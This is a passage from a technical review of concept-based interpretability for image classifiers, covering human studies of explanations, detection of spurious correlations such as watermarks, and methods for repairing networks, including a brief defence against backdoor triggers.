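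### Concepts that contribute to every decision

Deleting only a few concepts in early layers made FaCT's accuracy collapse. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues traced this to a small set of concepts that were active in every image. They suspect that these concepts represent the layer's average activations, which an ordinary autoencoder can store in its constants. FaCT's autoencoder has no constants, because they would keep the concept contributions from adding up exactly.

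Böhle and colleagues had seen something similar in B-cos networks without autoencoders. Some of these networks gave every class a large positive contribution from the edges of the image and used the object as evidence against the wrong classes. The explanations were correct but hard for people to understand. Either subtracting the average over all classes or changing the training targets removed most of the effect.

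A concept present in every image cannot by itself explain why two images received different labels, however large its contribution. The collapse also doesn't prove that these concepts carry much information, because deleting them leaves the upper layers with activations unlike any they normally receive, as zeroing the registers did in Parodi and colleagues' experiment. Replacing them with their average would be a fairer test. When the researchers protected the always-active concepts from deletion, the collapse disappeared, and FaCT's contributions still ranked the remaining concepts better than the two competing methods did.

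## Whether people can read the explanations and find faults

An accurate contribution score helps only if people understand it. Researchers have tested people's understanding by asking them to identify what a unit detects, predict a model's output, judge whether a model relies on something irrelevant, or make decisions with the model's help. These are separate abilities, so someone may recognise a floppy ear in a unit's example images and still be unable to predict whether the network will answer "Labrador retriever" or "beagle".

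### Identifying what a unit detects

Many studies, including the one of FaCT's concepts, only ask people to rate how interpretable a unit looks. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) used a test with right and wrong answers. Fifty-eight people saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the best match from five candidate concepts of the same class, each represented by example images. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. People chose correctly 72% of the time with concepts from ConEx, 58% with those from ACE, which groups similar image segments into concepts, and 34% with those from MCD.

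ConEx has an advantage on this test because it names every concept before anyone looks inside the network, instead of starting from the network's own units. A language model first lists visual attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation program finds them in photographs. Each concept's direction is the average activation for segments with the attribute minus the average for other segments. People can evidently tell such concepts apart, but the list would omit any pattern that the network uses and nobody has a word for.

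The names that a program assigns to existing units can also be unreliable because they depend on which labelled photographs it uses, and a reader who sees only the name can't detect this. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to name 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, each time with a different collection of labelled photographs, and 60 of the neurons got very different names. One was a "pool table" detector according to the first collection and a "horse" detector according to the second. Some of these neurons may be polysemantic, but that probably doesn't fully explain the differences, because the name from one collection usually scored below the method's threshold in the other.

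### Predicting the model's output

People who understand how a model decides should be able to predict its answers for new photographs. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with explanations built from predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions on hidden units.

VisionLogic works on the last hidden layer, where each unit's contribution to a logit is exactly its weight times its activation. It ranks the units by their contribution to the predicted class and adds them to an empty layer one at a time, updating the logits of all classes, until the predicted class comes out on top. The units added up to that point are the selected ones. For each class and each selected unit *j*, it then sets a threshold *T* and defines the predicate as

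*p*ⱼ(*x*) = 1 if *h*ⱼ(*x*) ≥ *T*, and 0 otherwise.

*T* is the unit's lowest activation among the training photographs of that class for which the procedure selected the unit. For units selected with a negative activation, the inequality is reversed and *T* is the highest such activation. To show what a predicate responds to, the program blurs parts of the photograph until the predicate switches from 1 to 0, then highlights the blurred region.

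The explanations are short, with a median of 1 selected unit per photograph for ResNet-50, 3 for a standard vision transformer, and 7 for Swin, another transformer. The explanations describe a decision but can't replace the classifier, because a predicate only records that a unit was active enough. A predicate can also have more than one meaning. For example, one ResNet-50 unit responds to both fox ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular.

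In the study, 465 people looked at photographs together with the model's answers and one kind of explanation. They then predicted the model's answers for new photographs without any explanation. Each person did this in three sessions. The table gives the average accuracy over the sessions:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
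| Pixel heatmap | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

Geng and colleagues chose the husky task to test whether people could detect a bias in the model. VisionLogic did significantly better on this task than every alternative, including giving no explanation. Its users improved from 75% in the first session to 91% in the third, while people without explanations went from 66% to 70%. In the otter task, VisionLogic was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT. In the fox task, which was about understanding the model's failures, none of the explanations helped, and people who saw no explanations had the highest average.

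People can learn something about a model from explanations by hidden units that they would not learn from its answers alone, but the benefit depends on the task. The comparison with ACE and CRAFT doesn't show which feature of VisionLogic caused the difference in results. VisionLogic selects units differently, checks regions by blurring them, and displays neatly outlined parts of the animal, and any of these could have helped.

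To study how the number of concepts in an explanation affects people, Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 participants photographs of scenes and asked which of four classes the model had predicted. Three groups received explanations that were weighted sums of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. These three groups marked each concept as present or absent in the photograph, and the interface computed a score for each class from their marks. A fourth group saw ten example images per class instead.

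| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | Not applicable | 60.0% |

In the last column, the prediction for the concept groups is the class with the highest score. The researchers kept only photographs where the correct marks would give the model's actual answer, so anyone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. People's mistakes in recognising the concepts made more than a third of the predictions wrong. Concepts had a small advantage over example images, which took less time.

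Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. This limit is based more on people's preferences than on their performance, since their predictions were about as accurate with 32 concepts as with 8, and they made many errors even with 8 named concepts. When participants could trade simplicity against correctness, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Marking every concept is more work than reading a list of the largest contributions.

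*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as stand-ins for people because human studies are slow and expensive. The language model receives a description of a text classifier's task, in most versions a list of the concepts that matter for each class, and sometimes example texts with the classifier's answers. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts. Running 24,560 combinations of classifier, dataset, explanation method and other settings with GPT-4o-mini cost about $7.

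Concepts found by non-negative matrix factorisation helped most overall, followed by those from sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. Two other standard ways of splitting up activations did worse than giving no explanation. Matrix factorisation also came first with two Gemini models. But explanations clearly helped only when the researchers hid the class names, for example by replacing "Surgeon" with "Class_0". With the real names, the stand-in seems to have classified the texts without using the concepts.

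People can take the same shortcut. Participants in Geng and colleagues' study predicted the model's answers for otters and beavers well without explanations, perhaps partly because they recognised the animals. Poché and colleagues concede they have no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order, so their results are more useful for choosing which methods to test on people than for replacing those tests.

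### Judging whether a model uses a known artefact

Achtibat and colleagues tested more directly whether people can find out what is wrong with a model, which predicting its ordinary answers doesn't require. They trained two VGG-16 classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who needed no knowledge of machine learning, saw explanations for images with the border and answered yes or no when asked whether the border had influenced the prediction. Each person saw explanations from one method, with 25 people per method.

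Some of them received CRP heatmaps for single channels, together with RelMax examples of what each channel detects. The others received one of four kinds of pixel heatmap: Grad-CAM, which is a class activation map, Integrated Gradients, LRP, or SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. The results for three of the methods were:

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
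|---|---|---|
| CRP with RelMax | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. CRP users were significantly more accurate overall than users of any of the four heatmap methods. Integrated Gradients users did barely better than chance. Grad-CAM users usually noticed when the border mattered, but they also said it mattered almost half the time when it did not. CRP users made that mistake about 27% of the time. This difference is consistent with Clark and colleagues' finding that heatmaps highlight watermarks whether or not the classifier uses them. With every method, people found it easier to confirm the border's influence than to rule it out.

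People's impressions of the explanations were misleading. CRP was the most effective method, but people rated it the least clear, possibly because it gave them more to look at. They rated the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and LRP the clearest. Integrated Gradients users were also the most confident, at about 77%, although CRP users were close behind at 76%.

The study is good evidence that channel-level explanations help non-experts check a specific suspicion. The heatmap groups did not get example images, so the study can't separate the benefit of those images from the benefit of scoring hidden units. Participants also knew exactly which artefact to look for, which an engineer inspecting a new classifier usually doesn't.

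### Making decisions with the model's help

A person may understand a model's reasons without making better decisions. Bogani and colleagues ran two trials of concept bottleneck models, with 705 participants in total. In the first, people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the concepts were features such as time pressure. In the second, they distinguished the two species of sparrow. Everyone classified ten items, of which the model got eight right, and received no feedback. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of help:

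| Help from the model | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts the user can change | 83% | 83% |

Concepts did not give a significant improvement over the label alone in either trial. This was true even for the sparrows, where people with concepts did significantly better than people without any help, while people with only the label did not.

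Some narrower results were more encouraging. When the model misclassified an email, people who could see its concepts but not change them were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only the label. Participants also used the controls sensibly. In the sparrow trial, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right.

About a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises the interactive group's accuracy in the sparrow trial to 86%, just significantly better than the label alone (*p* = 0.049). But this compares people who chose to engage with everyone in the other group, including those who would not have bothered. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that motivation may explain part of the difference, but say it can't explain all of it, because excluding the same kind of participant made no difference for the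 emails. This argument is not conclusive, because the email concepts were also more subjective and the task was more familiar.

An earlier pair of trials by Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, included professionals. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of skin lesions with help from a bottleneck model that detected clinical features such as plaques and scales. All twelve could change the concepts, and seven did. Those seven were right 78.6% of the time and the other five 78.0%, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few people. The trial had no group without concepts, so it can't show whether seeing them helped.

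The doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they changed a concept and 81.8% of the time when they didn't. Since the model was right about 70% of these photographs, Furby and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helped the doctors trust the model to the right degree. It is equally possible that the doctors changed concepts mostly when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

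In the second trial, 104 people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. People who saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of their cards, chose the best move more often than people who saw only the suggestion (91.0% against 84.6% with an accurate model, and 81.4% against 78.1% with a less accurate one). The improvement was significant in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.042), but this is weak evidence because each of the eight groups had 13 people and there were several such tests. Changing the concepts did not significantly improve people's choices further. Their changes often made the concepts more accurate without improving the moves the model recommended, which suggests that the model weighted the concepts differently than the players would have.

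These trials support giving people some help from a model, but they give little reason to expect that adding concepts improves decisions. The trials tested bottlenecks with named concepts. People first have to interpret learned features, so explanations based on them could well do worse as decision aids.

### A watermark shared by several classes

The models in the border study had a fault that the researchers planted. Achtibat and colleagues also found one in a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. They started with a photograph of a safe whose heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. To find the channels responsible, they computed a separate CRP heatmap for each channel *j* of a late layer and added up its values inside the band:

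*R*ⱼ(band) = Σᵢ *R*ᵢ(*x* | "safe", *j*), where *i* runs over the pixels of the band.

Channel 361, whose relevance examples revealed the lettering, was among the highest-scoring channels. The network still recognised the safe after the researchers silenced the top 20.

One photograph is not enough to establish Achtibat and colleagues' conclusion that the network works correctly for safes without watermarks. Channels outside the top 20 may also respond to the lettering, and a photograph of another safe may contain less evidence apart from the watermark. Running the network on many photographs of safes with the watermark erased would test the conclusion more directly.

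The researchers then looked for classes other than "safe" for which channel 361 matters. They found that photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers carry similar watermarks, and that the network uses the channel to recognise these classes too. Heatmaps for channel 361 confirmed that its relevance came from the characters in the watermarks. The lettering is thin and pale enough that people can easily overlook it, which may be why nobody removed these photographs from the dataset.

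This search is an advantage of working with hidden units. A heatmap explains one photograph, so someone would have had to inspect photographs of mops to find the watermark on them. All classes share the same channels, so a fault found in one class can be traced to others. The search also showed that removing the channel to fix the fault would remove legitimate evidence for "puma" and "spiderweb".

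### Errors predicted from a neuron's description

In the watermark case, the researchers explained behaviour the network had already shown. Predicting an error that nobody has observed is a harder test of an explanation, because a wrong explanation will usually lead to a wrong prediction.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe neurons by logical combinations of concepts instead of single labels. They found that people can use these descriptions to make "copy-paste" adversarial examples, which are inputs altered by hand so that the model's answer changes in a predictable way. Suppose a neuron responds to "wheel or round window" and supports the class "bus". Pasting a porthole onto a photograph of a shed should then push the network towards "bus", an edit that a description mentioning only wheels would not have suggested.

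The descriptions also showed that many neurons in networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another responded to superficial word cues that reflect biases in the training data. These neurons were associated with lower accuracy, whereas neurons that detect recognisable concepts in image classifiers were associated with higher accuracy.

A successful copy-paste example shows that the description is useful, but not necessarily that the neuron caused the error, because the pasted object can affect the answer through many other neurons. For example, most of the effect of Hesse and colleagues' suppressing patches probably came from evidence for other classes. One could check by pasting in the object while holding the neuron at its original activation. If the answer still changes, the description predicted the error but the neuron was not needed for it.

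### Faults that nobody suspected

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tried to find out whether explanations reveal a fault to someone who isn't looking for it. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants judged dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a spurious signal that the researchers had added to the training images of one class. The researchers warned only some participants about such signals. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

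Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
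| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only TCAV led people to clearly reject the faulty model, and only when they had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods are ineffective for finding unknown faults.

The medians suggest a slightly milder conclusion. People who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, with or without a warning. People who saw only predictions did not rate it lower. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but a median of 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team that relies on such ratings might still use the model.

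Tests without human participants help explain why the doubt was not stronger. Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees, with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the spurious signal. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers put them on the list of concepts to test. When the list contained only legitimate medical concepts, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of the sound and the faulty models. An engineer who doesn't think of testing for a hospital tag would therefore get scores similar to those of a sound model.

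Heatmaps don't need a list of concepts, but they gave little sign that the model was faulty when the X-rays lacked the tag. When the tag was present, they often highlighted it even for sound models. Neither heatmaps nor TCAV detected faults involving blurred backgrounds, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a way to compare very different kinds of explanation on this task. However, it evaluates the methods rather than the people reading the explanations, and a person with no reason to look for a fault might miss it even when it leaves a trace in the explanation.

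Adebayo and colleagues did not test methods like CRP, which rank a network's own channels and don't need a list of suspected concepts. In principle, a channel for faint lettering could appear near the top of the ranking for "safe" even if nobody had thought of watermarks. But people would still have to recognise the lettering in the channel's examples and realise that it has nothing to do with safes. Achtibat and colleagues' participants already knew about the border, so they did not have to do either. The researchers recommend studying the effect of such prior knowledge separately.

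## Repairing a network after finding a fault

An engineer who finds that a classifier relies on a watermark usually wants to remove that reliance and leave the rest of the classifier unchanged. Researchers have tried repairs ranging from switching off a few units to retraining the whole network under a new rule. They mostly test these repairs on datasets with a known shortcut. Waterbirds, for example, consists of images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land. A classifier that relies on the background fails on waterbirds on land, but its average accuracy over all images can hide this. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the network is least accurate. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, poses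 a similar problem when the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, because few of the blond people are men.

### Silencing units

The smallest repair holds the output of a few units constant and leaves every weight unchanged. Ghorbani and Zou tried it on a face-recognition network that made biased predictions about black women. Neuron Shapley can score a filter's effect on any measure of performance, so they scored each filter by its effect on this bias. Switching off the few filters most responsible reduced the bias without much loss of overall accuracy. They used the same method to find filters that make a network vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to cause an error.

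This repair requires test images labelled by group, to measure the disparity, but no retraining, so it suits people who have a network but not its training data. A harmful filter can also be useful for something else, as the watermark channel was for pumas and spiderwebs. Shapley values help here because they are additive, so a filter's value for a weighted sum of fairness and accuracy is the weighted sum of its two separate values. An engineer can look for filters that harm fairness and contribute little to accuracy. If there are none, silencing filters will reduce accuracy somewhat.

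### Projecting out a direction

When several channels share a fault, an engineer can remove a direction instead. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, review a method of this kind called P-ClArC, short for Projective Class Artifact Compensation. It starts from images with and without the artefact and finds a concept vector *v* that separates their activations, as TCAV does. If *v* has length 1, the simplest projection replaces a layer's activations *h* with

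*h′* = *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*.

The product *v* · *h* measures how far the activations extend in the artefact's direction, and the subtraction reduces this to zero. Since zero may be an unusual value, one can instead set it to *m*, the average of *v* · *h* over images without the artefact:

*h′* = *h* − (*v* · *h* − *m*)*v*

Suppose a layer has two channels, and let *v* = (0.8, 0.6) and *m* = 4. A photograph would have activations (2, 4), but a watermark adds (4, 3), giving *h* = (6, 7). Then *v* · *h* = 9, and the second formula subtracts 5*v* = (4, 3), which restores (2, 4) exactly. The simplest projection gives (−1.2, 1.6), whose first value is negative, and a ReLU layer never outputs negative values.

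A photograph without a watermark might have activations (9, 3). Its *v* · *h* is also 9, so the second formula changes the activations to (5, 0). If a class logit is the sum of the two channels, it falls from 12 to 5 although there was nothing to correct. Pahde and colleagues call such losses collateral damage.

A repair can severely reduce a network's accuracy. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) planted a pattern in one class of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network recognised 100% of that class's images with the pattern and 94.4% without it. After repair by P-ClArC with 20 cleaned images, those figures fell to 17.1% and 16.9%. The gap almost disappeared only because the network could hardly recognise the class any more, so a smaller gap is not enough to show that a repair worked.

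A conditional version, reactive P-ClArC, applies the projection only to images that meet some condition, such as a high value of *v* · *h*. Pahde and colleagues compared the two versions on ResNet-50 classifiers for three kinds of medical image, each with a planted artefact:

| Images and artefact | P-ClArC, clean images | Reactive, clean images | Reactive, images with the artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
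| Skin lesions, black circle | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Digestive tract, timestamp | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Chest X-rays, brightness | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The condition prevented much of the collateral damage, but the black circle still caused many errors. The condition also has to distinguish the images, and *v* · *h* does not do this in the two-channel example because it is 9 for both photographs. For the watermark channel, it might work better to condition on the predicted class and apply the projection to "safe" and "whistle" but not to "puma".

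Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, use a related method against backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding a trigger to some training images, so that the trigger later makes the network give an answer the attacker chose. In one experiment, the researchers took 100 images with and without a known trigger, averaged the difference in activations, and subtracted that average from the activations of images with the trigger. In the two-channel example, they would subtract (4, 3). For more than half of the combinations of attack, dataset and network, accuracy on images with the trigger came within one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. In the worst case, accuracy was 84.1% with the trigger and 97.5% on clean images. These results depend on knowing the trigger and choosing the best layer for each attack.

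### Editing weights in one layer

Weight editing changes the network once, instead of intervening each time it runs as silencing and projection do. Santurkar and colleagues adapted a weight-editing method to image classifiers in 2021. Yang and colleagues explain that the method can suit a classifier that fails on cars with wooden wheels, because the edit makes the activations for wooden wheels lead to those associated with cars.

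The method treats a layer as a table of associations. At each position, the layer multiplies the incoming activations *k* by its weights *W*. To make a particular input *k*\* produce a chosen output *v*\*, the edit sets

*W′* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ.

Here *C* summarises how the layer's inputs vary together over ordinary images, and Λ is a list of numbers chosen to bring the output for *k*\* as close as possible to *v*\*. The output for any other input *k* changes by Λ times the product (*C*⁻¹*k*\*) · *k*. When this product is near zero, the output barely changes, so the edit can preserve most of what the layer already does.

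Yang and colleagues use this edit to remove a fault. They set *k*\* to the activations from an image with an artefact and *v*\* to the output for a cleaned copy, so that the layer responds to the artefact roughly as if it were absent. They choose the layer using an attribution score, and repeat the procedure until the predictions for the two images are close enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far.

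They tested it on ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear beside some benign lesions. To make cleaned copies, they covered the patches by hand with skin from elsewhere in the photograph. The results were:

| Correction | Cleaned images | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 62.0% | 83.0% |
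| Fine-tuning | 20 | 53.0% | 64.5% |
| Edit to the last feature layer | 10 | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Edits to layers chosen by attribution | 10 | 61.0% | 62.5% |

The edits reduced the gap from 26 points to 1.5, much further than ordinary fine-tuning did, and used half as many images as the better fine-tuning run. But accuracy without patches did not improve, so the edited network stopped benefiting from the patch without getting better at judging the lesion. Yang and colleagues did not test retraining on a large, clean dataset, for which fine-tuning on 10 or 20 images is a weak substitute.

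An even smaller edit changes one weight per class. Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, first train the last layer of a copy of the network to recognise the spurious feature, such as a water background. They use the copy's activations and gradients to find the connection most specific to that feature. Then they return to the original network and replace the corresponding weight *w*ⱼ with

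−(*S* + 1)/*w*ⱼ,

where *S* is the sum of the squares of the class's other weights. Suppose a class score is 2*h*₁ + *h*₂ and *h*₁ detects water. Then *S* = 1, the new weight is −(1 + 1)/2 = −1, and the score becomes −*h*₁ + *h*₂. The full edit therefore makes water count against the class. To avoid overcorrecting, Hakemi and colleagues mix the old and new weights in an adjustable proportion. In this example, giving the new weight a share of two thirds would make the total weight on water zero.

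The edit raised worst-group accuracy from 75.3% to 93.2% on Waterbirds and from 48.8% to 84.9% on CelebA. In Hakemi and colleagues' comparison, DFR, which retunes the whole last layer using group labels, reached 92.9% and 88.3%. So editing one weight per class can compete with retraining on better-labelled data. The method needs information similar to group annotations, although Hakemi and colleagues say it doesn't need the annotations themselves. For CelebA, they trained the copy on gender labels for 202,599 photographs. They also recommend choosing the proportion by checking when a different group becomes the worst, which requires knowing each group's accuracy.

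### Retuning the last layer

After a repair removes one source of evidence, the weights on the remaining units may no longer be suitable. NeuronTune therefore silences units and then retrains the last layer. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, choose the units without labels for the shortcut. For each class and each unit in the last hidden layer, they compute

*δ* = median activation on misclassified images − median activation on correctly classified images.

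If a unit that detects land has a median activation of 3 on misclassified waterbirds and 1 on correctly classified ones, its *δ* is the difference, 2. The method sets every unit with a positive *δ* for any class to zero, then retrains the last layer on batches with equal numbers of each class.

The comparison with ordinary retuning is unusually direct. Worst-group accuracy was:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
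|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| Retuning without silencing units | 82.7% | 53.9% |
| NeuronTune, retuned on the training images | 92.2% | 83.1% |
| NeuronTune, retuned on held-out images | 92.5% | 87.3% |
| DFR, with group labels | 92.4% | 87.0% |

When the network was retuned on the training images, silencing the units added about 10 points on Waterbirds and 29 on CelebA. Retuning alone had gained roughly as much on Waterbirds but only 7 points on CelebA. The version retuned on held-out images matched retraining with group labels on both datasets, but it lost some average accuracy, which fell from 95.6% to 90.3% on CelebA. The units have to be chosen using images the network did not train on. When Zheng and colleagues chose them using the training images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was only 58.5%.

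Partially suppressing the units did not work. Reducing their activations to 20% of the original values gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.5% on CelebA, slightly below the 73.0% with no suppression. This is probably because the retrained last layer can multiply its weights by five and recover the same signal.

The score *δ* can lead NeuronTune to silence a useful unit. For example, a detector of landbird feathers may be more active on waterbirds that the network mistakes for landbirds than on those it classifies correctly, because the misclassified birds look more like landbirds. Zheng and colleagues argue that in a well-defined task, a unit that is misleading for one class cannot be a core feature of another, but similar species can share or nearly share a feature. NeuronTune's good results suggest that other units usually compensate for the loss of useful ones.

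### Removing concepts and retraining

In a concept bottleneck model, a person can mark a concept such as "forest" as irrelevant to the species of a bird and delete it. Enouen and Galhotra tested what should happen next. Six people marked the spurious concepts in two kinds of bottleneck. One, PIP-Net, represents concepts by image patches, and the other, Post-hoc CBM, uses named concepts. The researchers then compared deletion alone, deletion followed by ordinary retraining, and their own method, CBDebug. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was:

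| Correction | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Deletion | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Deleting concepts made Post-hoc CBM worse, perhaps because it had only about 10 to 30 concepts and relied heavily on the deleted ones. Ordinary retraining used the same biased photographs, so the model learned substitutes for the deleted concepts. After this retraining, "water" was among the strongest concepts for waterbirds and "bamboo" among the strongest for landbirds. With CBDebug, the strongest concepts were parts and colours of the bird.

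CBDebug uses the deleted concepts to change the training data. It first records how active each deleted concept is in every training image. It then trains a small classifier to tell the real pairs of concept activations and class labels from pairs with the labels shuffled. If *η* is the estimated probability that a pair is shuffled, the image's weight in retraining is

*u* = *η*/(1 − *η*).

A waterbird on a beach fits the real pattern, so it might get *η* = 0.2 and a weight of 0.25, while a waterbird on grass might get *η* = 0.8 and a weight of 4. CBDebug also pastes or blends spurious concepts into low-weight images, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. The label stays the same, so the background becomes less useful for predicting it.

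This is close to retraining on better data, using the explanation to identify what is wrong with the data. Results for CBDebug with Post-hoc CBM varied widely across the six sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and reweighting without the added images did slightly better, at 55.6%. CBDebug also treats a concept as spurious for every class, so it could not preserve a feature that is spurious for safes but legitimate for pumas.

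### Penalising an artefact's presence and absence

Researchers can also train the network so that its attribution to an artefact stays small, instead of removing units or concepts. One well-known method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), penalises the gradient of the prediction with respect to pixels in a region marked as irrelevant. Hesse and colleagues used a similar penalty to test whether a repair must address encoded absences, cases in which a missing feature counts as evidence.

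They took skin-lesion photographs from ISIC and balanced the classes, with 1,168 photographs for training and 524 for testing. They then added a coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. A network can exploit the patch by using it to raise the "benign" logit or to lower the "malignant" logit. Adding 4 to the first has the same effect on the decision as subtracting 4 from the second, and ordinary training may produce both behaviours.

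The networks were versions of ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues trained them for 20 further passes over the data, with five runs for each method. The ordinary penalty covers only the effect of the patch on the correct class, "benign":

loss = classification loss + 2*λ* · *A*(benign)/*P*

*A*(benign) is the total size of the patch's pixel shares in the "benign" logit, from Integrated Gradients, and *P* is the area of the patch. Hesse and colleagues call this presence debiasing. Their extension also penalises the patch's shares in the "malignant" logit:

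loss = classification loss + *λ* · [*A*(benign) + *A*(malignant)]/*P*

The factor of 2 in the ordinary version keeps the total weight of the penalties comparable. Both versions need a mask that shows where the patch is in each image.

Hesse and colleagues tested the networks with the patches on benign images as in training, with the patches on malignant images instead, and with no patches. The table gives average accuracy, with the figures for benign and malignant images in brackets:

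| Training | Patches as in training | Patches reversed | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased data, no penalty | 0.99 (1.00, 0.99) | 0.02 (0.04, 0.00) | 0.51 (0.04, 0.99) |
| Presence penalised | 0.92 (0.96, 0.88) | 0.41 (0.66, 0.17) | 0.77 (0.66, 0.88) |
| Presence and absence penalised | 0.89 (0.91, 0.88) | 0.59 (0.74, 0.43) | 0.81 (0.74, 0.88) |
| Data without the bias | Not given | Not given | 0.81 (0.84, 0.77) |

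Without a penalty, the network learned almost nothing except whether a patch was present, and it called nearly every image without a patch malignant. Penalising presence helped considerably, but the network still misclassified 83% of malignant lesions with a patch. Penalising absence as well reduced this to 57%. With both penalties, the average accuracy on images without patches matched that of a network trained without the bias.

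The separate figures for the two classes do not fully support Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that their strategy removes the bias. The corrected network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch and 43% with one, so adding a patch still made it miss about half of the malignant lesions it would otherwise have found. The corrected network and the network trained on unbiased data had the same average of 0.81, but the corrected one recognised fewer benign lesions and more malignant ones, as one would expect if a missing patch still counted slightly towards "malignant".

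The experiment gave similar results under other conditions. When only half of the training samples had the bias, accuracy with reversed patches was 0.41 without a penalty, 0.46 with the presence penalty and 0.64 with both. Accuracy without patches was 0.82 or 0.83 in all three cases, so testing only on images without patches would not have revealed the difference. For a vision transformer trained with the full bias, accuracy with reversed patches was 0.16, 0.56 and 0.60 respectively.

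The extended penalty roughly doubled the computation, and more classes would increase it further. Hesse and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty, *λ*, by measuring performance on unbiased data. A team couldn't do this if all its photographs shared the bias, and if it had enough unbiased ones, it could retrain the network on those instead.

### Training against an explanation

Penalising attribution may teach the network only to make its explanation look right, a risk that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* raised in 2018.

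This happened in part in the skin-lesion experiment. Before correction, the patch received 40% of the attribution on images with the patches arranged as in training. Penalising this attribution reduced it to 8%, but the network still relied on the patch. The heatmap for "malignant" on a benign image showed the patch as strong negative evidence, and accuracy with reversed patches was only 0.41. The penalty had mainly changed the explanation it measured, and part of the reliance remained in the logit whose explanation it did not measure. Someone who checked only the heatmaps behind the 8% figure would have thought that the repair had nearly succeeded.

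The penalty changed the network's behavior as well as the explanation, since accuracy with reversed patches rose from 0.02 to 0.41. But the patch still caused many errors, even though its share of attribution was only 7% to 8% after both logits were included. A low attribution score is therefore weak evidence of a repair when the network was trained to reduce attribution to the patch.

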